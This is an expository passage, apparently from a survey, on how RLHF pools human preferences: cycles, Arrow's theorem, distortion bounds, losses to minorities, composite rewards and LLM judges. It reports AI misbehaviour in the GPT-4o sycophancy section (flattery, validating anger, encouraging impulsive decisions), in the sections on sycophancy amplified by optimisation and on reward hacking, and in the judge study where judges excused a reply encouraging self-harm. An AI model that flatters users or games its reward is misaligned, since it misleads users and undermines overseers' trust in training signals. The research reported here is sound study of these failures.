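
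This cycle is among models, each judged on many different prompts, so it doesn't show that preferences among responses to a single prompt would cycle. It could also be due to chance. The twenty models form 190 pairs, with an average of about 174 votes per pair, some of them ties, so the standard error of a vote share is about 4 percentage points. That is enough to reverse a close result.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), a much larger analysis of the same site, found clear departures from the Bradley–Terry model. Across 1.8 million votes, comparisons between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the fitted scores implied, and comparisons between different sizes from one generation were 1.26 times as decisive. The paper suggests that people judge near-copies on the few details in which they differ. Correcting for this improved predictions of new votes but barely changed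 the order of the leaderboard, so the main error was in how far apart the scores placed similar models. Preferences among responses to individual prompts can still cycle when the order of models is stable.

Disagreement need not produce cycles. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, analysed human choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should hit. A mixture of three rankings described the choices, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The first tended to favour saving children and pregnant women, and the second tended to favour saving doctors and executives. If 59% of people always followed one ranking, every majority vote would match it, so there would be no cycle, whatever the other 41% preferred. The estimated rankings are noisier than that, but a split into distinct groups is not enough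 to produce a cycle.

Developers may also remove cycles before anyone counts them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, calls human preferences "often intransitive" and treats cycles in the raw data as inconsistencies to resolve. Its developers train a reward model, check it against human-verified labels, and correct or reduce the weight of comparisons that contradict the model. Since the model gives each response one score, it will contradict at least one vote in every cycle, including cycles that reflect what people really preferred.

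### Cycles made by language models

Most published cycle rates are for LLM judges, which are language models that compare responses in place of people. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan and colleagues found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. They tested only groups of three answers in which the first two judgements formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C, so a judge choosing at random would have a rate of 50%. A cycle always passes this filter, but a consistent ranking passes only a third of the time if the answers come in random order. In that case, the three rates would correspond to about 2%, 4% and 6% of all groups.

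*Back to Blackwell* (2026) tested LLM judges on 100 prompts and also found that cycles were frequent once each prompt had enough responses. Judging separate items on a checklist reduced cycles but did not eliminate them. The paper counts prompts with any cycle separately from prompts with no Condorcet winner, since a cycle among weak responses may not affect which response is best.

Chance doesn't explain all of these inconsistencies. Chawla and colleagues repeatedly asked seven models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They tested a stricter condition than the absence of cycles: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. A model can violate this condition without producing a cycle. In nearly every case, the models violated it more than a single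 ranking with random noise would allow, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed.

Chawla and colleagues attribute cycles in an LLM's answers to several rankings within one model, like voters in a parliament. Their results on factual questions suggest another source. DeepSeek-R1 14B was persistently inconsistent about the population of Denver, which is a factual error rather than a conflict of tastes. A cycle in an LLM judge's answers is therefore poor evidence about people's preferences.

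Some datasets contain cycles because researchers put them there. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) took responses with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, then varied which quality decided each comparison so that A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. This produced four datasets of 216 to 363 examples. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) built similar data and added a fourth response that beats the other three. Researchers can use such datasets to test whether a method represents cycles, but not to measure how common cycles are. A person could produce the same cycle by judging each pair on whichever quality stood out.

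### Does Arrow's theorem apply?

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty goes beyond simple majority voting. With three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all these conditions for every possible set of voters:

- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two, and not on what they think of C.
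- The result is a consistent ranking, with no circles.
- No single person's preferences always decide the outcome.

Mishra applies this to RLHF and concludes that no voting rule can align a model with everyone while respecting democratic norms. He recommends that developers publish the voting rule they use and build models for particular groups instead of seeking universal alignment.

The theorem applies to the step that combines several people's rankings of the same responses. Standard RLHF avoids the contradiction by violating the second condition, as happened in the colour survey when adding green changed the order of red and blue. With unrestricted scores and idealised data, the fitted reward meets the other three conditions. Arrow's result means that a developer must give up at least one condition, which supports Mishra's case for disclosing the rule, but it does not make every available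 rule equally bad or undemocratic.

Mishra's stronger claim, that universal alignment is impossible, relies on a theorem by Amartya Sen. Sen showed that a rule which always respects unanimous preferences can't also guarantee each of two people the final say over one private matter. The theorem is correct, but Mishra's example doesn't produce the conflict. One annotator ranks three statements about a political party 3, 1, 2 from best to worst, and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1. The first has the final say between 1 and 3, and the second between 2 and 3. Choosing statement 2 respects both rights and violates no unanimous preference. Sen's theorem also concerns a single choice that binds everyone, whereas a chatbot can often give different users different answers.

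Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, doubt that results about elections apply directly to RLHF. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks them all. In RLHF, each annotator sees only a few of the unlimited possible responses, and the reward must score responses that nobody has judged. Dai and Fleisig argue that some conditions need reformulating and others may not matter, and they warn against reading Arrow's theorem as proof that direct public input can't work.

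This is a good reason not to judge RLHF by the theorem alone, but the conflict remains even with an endless supply of responses. If three groups rank three kinds of answer so that the majority preferences form a circle, a reward that generalises perfectly to new examples of each kind will still contradict a majority.

Dai and Fleisig's version of the Condorcet condition avoids cycles by replacing majorities with averages. It requires one response to score above another when the population values it more on average by at least a set margin. Averages can be ranked from highest to lowest, so they can't run in a circle. But to apply the condition, a developer needs to know how much each person values a response, and a choice between two responses doesn't record that.

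## Who loses when everyone's preferences are pooled?

Response A can win exactly half of its comparisons with response B and still be much better for people on average. We can measure each person's gain from A over B in log-odds, the unit of the reward margin. Someone who gains 1 from A then chooses it with probability σ(1), or 73%.

If nobody cares which response they get, A wins 50% of comparisons. Now suppose that 32.4% of people gain 4 from A and the other 67.6% lose 1. A's vote share is

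$$0.324\,\sigma(4) + 0.676\,\sigma(-1) = 0.324(0.982) + 0.676(0.269) \approx 0.50$$

A reward model would give A and B the same score in both cases. But in the second case, A's average benefit is higher than B's by 0.324 × 4 − 0.676 × 1 = 0.62.

A minority with strong preferences loses because each person's vote has limited influence, however much they care. A gain of 4 raises the chance of choosing A to 48 percentage points above even, and a loss of 1 lowers it to 23 points below, so four times the stake has only about twice the influence. Asking one person the same question many times would reveal how much they care, since people choose less consistently between responses they value almost equally. Preference datasets instead mix single answers from many people, which hides how much each person cares.

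### How large can the loss be?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss with a ratio called distortion. They assume that each person's benefit u from a response lies between 0 and 1, and that the person prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The choice sharpness β sets how reliably people pick the response they value more. Distortion is then

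$$\frac{\text{highest average benefit that any permitted policy could deliver}}{\text{average benefit that the method's policy delivers}}$$

for the population in which this ratio is worst. With a distortion of 2, users might get only half the benefit that was available.

Some loss is unavoidable, even with unlimited data. Suppose β is 4.6, meaning people choose the worst possible response over the best 1% of the time, and there are 100 responses. Response A is worth 1 to 10.5% of people and nothing to the rest. Each of the other 99 is worth 0.05 to the remaining 89.5% and nothing to the first group. People's choices between any two responses then split 50–50, so a developer could find A only by luck, even though its average benefit is 0.105, compared with 0.045 for each of the others.

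That is a ratio of 2.3. With more responses and smaller benefits for the majority, it approaches

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is 2.34 when β is 4.6, and close to β/2 when β is large. No method can guarantee less if each person supplies one comparison. If people supply several, a method might find A from patterns within each person's answers, but the limit still holds for any rule that rarely picks a response that loses to all the others.

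People who choose less reliably face a lower minimum loss. If they pick the worst response over the best one 10% of the time, β is 2.2 and the formula gives a minimum of 1.37. Their mistakes are informative because people make more of them when they care less about which response they get.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on leaving the reference policy | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
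| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF or DPO | Between about β and order β² | Can grow exponentially in β, or without bound |

Nash learning looks for a policy that no permitted alternative beats on average, so its policy at least ties with the one that would benefit people most. Gölz and colleagues prove that any policy that does this delivers at least 1/2.34 of the best policy's benefit when β is 4.6.

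RLHF has a weaker guarantee because the response with the highest reward only has to do well against the average competitor. The proof links that response to the average competitor, and then the average competitor to the best response. Each step contributes a factor of 2.34, so the upper limit without a KL constraint is 2.34², or about 5.5.

### Where the exponential loss comes from

Gölz and colleagues prove the exponential result with three responses, A, B and C. In a version with β at 4.6, 95% of people value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0. The other 5% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0.

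| Response | Average benefit | People who prefer it to C |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 0.21 | About 5% |
| B | 0.05 | About 6% |
| C | 0.95 | |

About 70% of people prefer A to B. But suppose C makes up 98% of the responses in the comparison data. Then almost every comparison involving A or B is against C, and B does slightly better than A in those comparisons, so B gets a higher reward.

This would do no harm if the policy could produce C. But suppose the reference policy writes A and B equally often and essentially never writes C. A KL limit of log 2 is just enough to move all the probability to A or to B. RLHF moves it to B, and users get an average benefit of 0.05 when they could have had 0.21.

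The loss grows quickly as people choose the option they prefer more consistently. A and B then both lose to C nearly every time, so the majority's preference for A over B almost disappears from the data and a smaller minority can outweigh it. If β is 10 and A is worth 0.1 to the majority, two people in 10,000 are enough to put B ahead, provided C is more than 20,000 times as common in the data as A or B. Users then get one five-hundredth of the benefit they could have had.

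The unbounded result applies only when the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues raise this as a concern for Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

### When RLHF is nearly optimal on average

In the example, C dominates the comparison data, but the reference policy almost never produces it. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. Let B* be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio of a response's frequency in the comparison data to its frequency under the reference policy. For a representative range of KL penalties, they prove that RLHF's distortion is of order βB*, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the comparison data match the reference policy's outputs, the distortion is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant.

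Because B* is a logarithm, even a large mismatch causes only a moderate loss. Suppose the reference policy in the example wrote C once in a million responses. The same KL limit would then allow a policy that writes C about 7% of the time, and RLHF would use most of the allowed KL divergence to write C more often because C has the highest reward. The best permitted policy would deliver only about 1.3 times as much benefit as RLHF's, compared with 4 times before. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

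When a developer collects comparisons on the reference policy's outputs, the compared responses automatically match what that policy produces. The match isn't automatic if the developer reuses a public dataset of other models' responses or deliberately shows annotators unusual ones.

The guarantee applies to RLHF with reward clipping, which replaces any score beyond a set limit with the limit itself so that one extreme score can't dominate the policy. The guarantee doesn't automatically cover systems without clipping.

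These bounds are also a poor guide to typical users, because they describe the worst population that fits the assumptions, for a single prompt and a policy flexible enough to reach the theoretical optimum. To calculate the distortion in a real population, researchers would have to know how much each person values each response. Even a distortion of 1 means only that the average value is as high as possible. In the three-response example, a policy that always wrote C would achieve the highest average while giving 5% of people nothing.

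### What happens to a minority group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) compares what a group gets from RLHF with what it would get from a policy trained for that group alone. It proves that the gap has a minimum size, which increases as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the population shrinks.

They call this an impossibility result for training with a single reward, but the problem is broader, because no single policy can be best for two groups that want different things. Their proposed alternative, which tries to raise the benefit of the worst-off group, still produces a single policy, so the result is also a compromise.

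To see how much a smaller group loses, researchers had GPT-4 play two groups of users with different preferences and trained a reward model on their combined choices.

| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy on majority's choices | Accuracy on minority's choices |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

Most of the minority's loss occurs between the first two rows, so a group can lose heavily even when it makes up a third of the population. A figure below 50% means that the reward ranks responses opposite to the minority's preferences more often than not.

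Policies trained on a single reward showed the same pattern on three pairs of simulated groups. When the two groups in a pair were the same size, GPT-4 judged that the trained model served one of them better than the original model did 52% to 54% of the time. When that group was outnumbered 10 to 1, this fell to 45% or 46%. Each figure comes from only 50 prompts and could be off by several points, but it fell in all three pairs. Everyone in a simulated group also had the same instructions, so its members were probably much more alike than real people.

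A study of real annotators offers weaker evidence that pooling silences minorities. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained classifiers on social media posts that three people had each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. They report that when annotators disagreed, about 70% of predictions followed the majority and 30% matched a dissenter. But the classifier trained on majority labels was only 58% accurate on those posts, so the 70% seems to include predictions that matched none of the annotators. That classifier agreed with the majority about twice as often as with a dissenter (58% to 29%), and the vote on most disputed posts was also 2 to 1, so it matched dissenters about as often as their share of the votes would suggest. The study did not test RLHF, where optimisation could magnify the effect.

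### How far apart are real groups?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. They report, for example, that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. The percentages appear to be changes in the odds of a higher rating, which is what their regression estimates, so the differences are smaller than they sound. The last column below shows what each percentage would mean if 50% of the comparison group gave a rating above some point on the scale.

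| Groups and quality rated | Change in odds | Share above the same point |
|---|---:|---:|
| Men compared with women, toxicity | −18% | 45% |
| Men compared with women, stereotypical bias | −21% | 44% |
| Conservatives compared with liberals, emotional awareness | +27% | 56% |
| Black compared with white participants, emotional awareness | +44% | 59% |
| Black compared with white participants, sensitivity | +58% | 61% |
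| Ages 51–60 compared with 18–30, helpfulness | −41% | 37% |

People within each group also disagreed a lot. On toxicity, agreement within groups was between 0.33 and 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models on each group's ratings separately. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. This gap is about a seventh of the 0.242 reduction from training on everyone's toxicity ratings. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on white participants' ratings than on Black participants'.

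The choice of annotators changes a model's behaviour, but GPT-4o-mini did the final scoring, so a lower score for emotional awareness doesn't mean that conservative or Black users would like the resulting model less. To find out which group loses, the researchers would need to have each group judge both the model trained on its own ratings and the one trained on the other group's.

Kirk and colleagues used the PRISM data to simulate letting a few people choose one of 21 language models for everyone. They repeatedly drew a panel from their American participants, found the model it rated highest, and measured how well that model suited others. Smaller panels were more likely to choose badly. Panels of 100 white people appeared to choose better for the population as a whole than representative panels of the same size, but non-white participants did worse under the white panels' choices, a loss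 that the overall average would not show.

Model rankings also varied by region. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher in Africa. But which of the top ten models came first also varied across random samples of 100 people, so some of these regional differences could be due to chance.

When the most widely liked model appeared with three others, American participants preferred its response only 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but they still preferred another response more than half the time. Some of those choices reflect one weak answer or an inconsistent rating rather than a lasting difference in taste.

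### When nobody offers the response a group wants

Pooling can only count preferences between responses that annotators see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday prompts, participants chose between responses written to reflect different values. The main analysis used two contrasts from research on global values: secular versus traditional values, and self-expression versus economic and physical security.

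In every country, people's average choices clustered around the balanced responses, but many people leaned towards each combination of values. Some of this spread is probably chance, because each participant saw only about seven prompts for each contrast.

The researchers then classified the responses of 21 language models to the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and their range covered only 41% of people's scores, even counting anyone who leaned further in those directions than the models did. When a model wrote four responses to a prompt, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, on average.

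This makes some preferences almost impossible to learn. In one experiment, GPT-4o relabelled the PRISM data by choosing whichever response better fitted a given value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on these choices beat the original model only about half the time when GPT-4o judged them on that value. The researchers then replaced the PRISM responses with new sets, each made by asking a single model for four responses representing diverse values. Win rates rose to between 70% and 90%. A group with traditional values could therefore honestly compare thousands of ordinary model outputs and barely change the model.

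Zhang, Milli and colleagues built Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons that uses these more varied responses. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can measure how groups differ on the same prompt.

### Group membership or individual taste?

Individual differences seem to matter more than demographic ones. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) used data from 2,614 annotators to train a language model to predict how particular people would rate texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. Telling the model an annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions a little. Giving it an identification number for each annotator, so that it could learn that person's habits, improved them much more. Adding the demographic details to the identification number made no substantial difference.

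Demographic details gave almost no improvement for people who were not in the training data. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the earlier gain came mainly from people whose unusual combinations of attributes had identified them as individuals. Participants rated texts rather than choosing between chatbot responses, and the demographic details left out politics and nationality, so group membership could matter more for other questions.

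A small average effect can also hide a large difference for one group. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, a 2025 study of sexism labels on tweets, attributes 92% of the variation to the tweets and the other 8% to demographics and unexplained error combined. Yet annotators from Africa had far lower odds of calling a tweet sexist (odds ratio 0.06). A small group can disagree sharply with everyone else and still account for little of the total variation.

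Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that a pooled reward serves an average user who closely matches no real person. The five-country survey partly contradicts this, since balanced responses were close to what many people chose. But Gârbacea points out that someone can be in the minority on formality, detail and style at once. Suppose people split 60–40 on ten independent questions. Only 0.6% would be in the majority on all ten, so nearly everyone would lose on at least one. If instead the same people were in the minority each time, 40% would lose on every question and the rest on none.

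The identification numbers in Orlikowski and colleagues' experiment helped because people's ratings followed consistent personal patterns. Some of that consistency may only reflect habits in using a rating scale, such as always scoring generously. But if it extends to preferences between responses, the same people will lose repeatedly even when they share no obvious demographic trait, and comparing average satisfaction by gender or country won't identify them.

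## What else enters the reward, and what does optimisation do to it?

The pooled judgements of annotators are often only one part of the reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT on signals from many sources. They cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like them. In the simplest arrangement, a developer adds such signals together:

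$$R(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y) + \dots$$

The weights w determine which signal counts more when two conflict. Developers rarely publish these weights, so outsiders usually can't tell how much of the final reward comes from human comparisons.

### What developers add

| Part of the reward | How the developer computes it | Whose judgement it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score | A reward model fitted to comparisons | Annotators |
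| User reactions | A model that predicts thumbs-up or similar | Users who chose to react |
| Verifiable correctness | A check against a known answer or a software test | Whoever wrote the task |
| Rubric score | An LLM judge marks each item on a list | Whoever wrote the list, and the judge's developers |
| Safety score | A classifier or LLM judge applies a policy | The developer |
| Length and format | A fixed rule or formula | The developer |

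Verifiable rewards suit mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. Even there, developers usually want more than correctness. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists style, consistency and the length of the answer or reasoning as further targets, and cites 2026 reports from Microsoft and Xiaomi.

For tasks with no single right answer, many developers now use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an LLM judge marks one by one. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), a paper on grading essays, gives the usual formula:

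$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here c_j is 1 if the response satisfies item j and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a rubric for medical answers gives a weight of 3 to recommending a doctor, 2 to stating the maximum dose and 1 to staying under 200 words. An answer that does the first two but runs over 200 words scores 5/6. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that mixing verifiable and rubric rewards worked better than using either alone.

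The reward can also include user reactions collected in the product. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers at Meta trained a model to predict whether users would give a response a "love" reaction, then combined its predictions with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They also used this model to forecast whether a change to the chatbot would please users. If the reaction model overrates some kind of response, the forecast will too.

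Human comparisons still influence the reward in several of these systems, though sometimes only indirectly. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics and rewards it with +1 when the resulting scores favour the response that people preferred, and −1 otherwise. The shortest successful rubric receives 1.1 instead, provided the successful rubrics average at least five items. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains its judge to match the median scores given by several leading language models, so people's preferences affect the reward only through what those models learned earlier.

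In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a large judge on Reddit users' votes for short stories, used it to label more pairs of stories, and trained smaller judges on those labels. The large judge matched the votes on 79% of test pairs, and a smaller one matched the large judge on 83%. If these errors were independent, the smaller judge would match the votes only about 69% of the time.

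### When a language model does the judging

An LLM judge can apply a written rule to millions of responses, but its verdict may depend on how the developer presents the rule. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested six judges on 500 conversations and 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published specification. Each judge assessed every rule in a separate request, then all the rules at once.

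In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old. The chatbot said melatonin was generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked the conversation against only the rule on giving regulated advice, but found none when it checked all 57 rules together.

Liao and colleagues score a verdict of "violated" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "not violated" as 0. They count a judge as inconsistent on a conversation if its verdict on the whole list of rules differs from the highest verdict it gives when judging each rule separately. Judges were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of conversations when the list had two rules and 40–80% when it had all 57.

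Some of that growth may come from the measure itself. A judge that wrongly flagged each rule 1% of the time would flag at least one of 57 rules in 44% of conversations. But the researchers also compared verdicts rule by rule, which avoids this problem. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant shift, nearly always towards leniency. When the rule against pursuing unassigned goals appeared in the full list, all six judges were less likely to find a violation of it.

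The lenient verdict isn't always wrong. Many of the largest shifts concerned style rules, such as "be warm" or "be concise", and a judge given only one such rule may apply it too strictly. Leniency is harder to defend in Liao and colleagues' example of a chatbot that said yes when a user asked whether their family would be better off if they died. One judge found that the reply encouraged self-harm when given only the rule against doing so, but excused it when given the full list of rules.

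When the judges had to give a verdict on each rule before the overall verdict, three became more consistent and two became less consistent. Training a judge to be consistent helped, as did rewriting the rules. Without such changes, the same rulebook can produce two different rewards, depending on whether the judge considers the rules one at a time or all together.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

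OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

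OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account, published on 2 May, explained that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

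Suppose the main signal scores a candid response 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If the signals are weighted 0.8 and 0.2, the candid response wins by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 makes it lose by 0.2, even though neither group of people has changed its preferences. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its own. It also has not said how much of the main signal came from annotators' comparisons.

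*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes, but does not test, a reason why thumbs data could favour agreement. People who give a thumbs up or down in ChatGPT are always judging responses to their own prompts. If a prompt contains a mistaken belief, the person judging the response usually holds it, and may see a correction as a bad answer. Contractors who judge responses to other people's prompts share such beliefs less often.

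Before the release, OpenAI ran A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their behaviour with that of others. Users seemed to like the update, and the company's automated evaluations also looked good, but some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Thumbs ratings are poorly suited to catching a bias that comes from rewarding them. The company's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, so no other measurement was likely to reveal the problem.

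Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. It also reports that this version had won the A/B tests because users came back more often. Return visits measure behaviour and may be weak evidence of whether people thought the answers were good.

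After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction, and planned an optional early trial for some updates. For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, so it dealt with one unwanted effect of a composite reward partly by adding another term to it.

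### How optimisation enlarges a small margin

Even a small error in the combined reward can have a large effect on the trained model. The optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/λ), so a small λ turns a narrow lead into a large difference in frequency. In the colour survey, the fitted scores put red 0.31 above blue, although 60% of people prefer blue. If the reference policy names both colours equally often, the optimal policy divides its answers between them like this:

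| KL penalty weight λ | Red answers for each blue answer | Share of red |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.4 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 21 | 95% |
| 0.05 | About 450 | 99.8% |

The reward misrepresents what the majority prefers in every row. Users would barely notice the error with λ at 1, because blue still appears 42% of the time, but blue has almost disappeared by the time λ is 0.1.

Optimisation also suppresses minority answers even when the reward ranks everything correctly. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, where four policies get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% support. RLHF raises these shares to the power 1/λ. If λ is 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to recommend each policy, it would end up recommending the leading one more than 99.99%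 of the time. They report that λ is typically between 0.01 and 0.1.

Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of variety. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward and argues that the penalty only counteracts the loss. The mathematics supports the second explanation. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response, since any other response lowers the average.

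Slocum and colleagues still identify a real problem with the penalty, which is that one weight controls both how varied the responses are and how closely they follow the reference policy. Their alternative gives each its own weight. With α for variety and β for closeness to the reference, a response that a share p of people prefer has probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\; p^{1/\alpha}$$

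Setting α to 1 makes the model give responses in proportion to people's preferences, apart from the influence of the reference policy. But if β stays at 0.1, that influence is very weak. Before accounting for people's votes, a garbled response that the reference policy is a million times less likely to write than a fluent one becomes only about four times less likely. In the researchers' experiments, quality fell when they increased variety too much, and an intermediate setting worked best. They also acknowledge that favouring the majority is useful when the minority answers are mistakes.

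A strong KL penalty can produce the opposite failure. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls it "preference collapse" when a lopsided reference policy overwhelms people's preferences. Suppose the reference policy writes A 99 times as often as B, while 70% of people prefer B. With λ at 1, the optimal policy still writes A about 98% of the time. The researchers observed preference collapse in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

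In theory, pass-or-fail rewards preserve variety, because all passing answers get the same score and so keep their relative frequencies. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real network usually can't represent a policy that does this exactly. When the penalty is weak, training favours whatever reachable policy passes most often, even if it produces only a few kinds of answer.

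The strength of optimisation can change which behaviour increases. In the earlier sycophancy example, most agreeing responses scored above the disagreeing ones, but the rest scored so low that the average for agreeing responses was slightly lower. Very weak optimisation reduces agreement slightly, because its effect depends on average scores. Stronger optimisation favours the highest-scoring responses, so agreement increases. If the reference policy agrees half the time, the optimal policy with λ = 1 agrees 76% of the time, because weighting by exp(r/λ) makes the high-scoring agreeing responses more common and nearly eliminates the low-scoring ones.

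*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also tested real reward models. For each question that contained a user's mistaken belief, the researchers generated 64 responses that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of questions. The researchers then generated several new responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the model agreed with users more on the questions where agreement had the higher average reward, and less on the others.

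### When a higher reward stops meaning a better response

In a 2023 study, Gao and colleagues measured the effect of a reward model's errors. They used one reward model in place of people, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and optimised against the imitations. As the square root of the KL divergence increased, quality, as scored by the original model, rose and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern in RLHF, in DPO and in methods that select among finished responses. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less.

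Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They imagine that the true values of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the average improvement is at most

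$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first limit applies because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't improve much. The second applies because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and a developer who has learned nothing about the others can only choose the best of these. With 300,000 comparisons and p at 0.001, the second limit is 3.6 standard deviations. Ten times as much data raises it only to 4.2. With the smaller dataset, a KL divergence above about 6.4 nats can't improve the result and may make it worse.

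In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, curves of this shape explained 97–99% of the variation in performance. The formula covers errors from too little data but not errors from pooling, which more votes from the same population can't correct.

A more accurate judge doesn't always train a better model. Raychev and colleagues found that judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories than judges that answered immediately. Yet policies trained with the judges that answered immediately reached higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings. One policy trained with a reasoning judge rose to a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, its best version would beat its final version about 85% of the time.

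Both ratings came from the large judge that had labelled the smaller judges' training data. That judge also answered without reasoning, so it may have shared quirks with the judges that did best. The two kinds of judge were trained differently too, and a limited follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive. The fall from 803 to 501 is better evidence because it compares versions of one policy under one evaluator.

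### When the reward depends on who happened to answer

Training can also base the reward on one person's answer, chosen at random from several. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines this in Rank-GRPO, a method for training language models to recommend films. The data come from Reddit, where an average of 5.3 people reply to each request. Rank-GRPO picks one reply, has the model write eight lists of 20 titles, and rewards each list for the titles that person also named.

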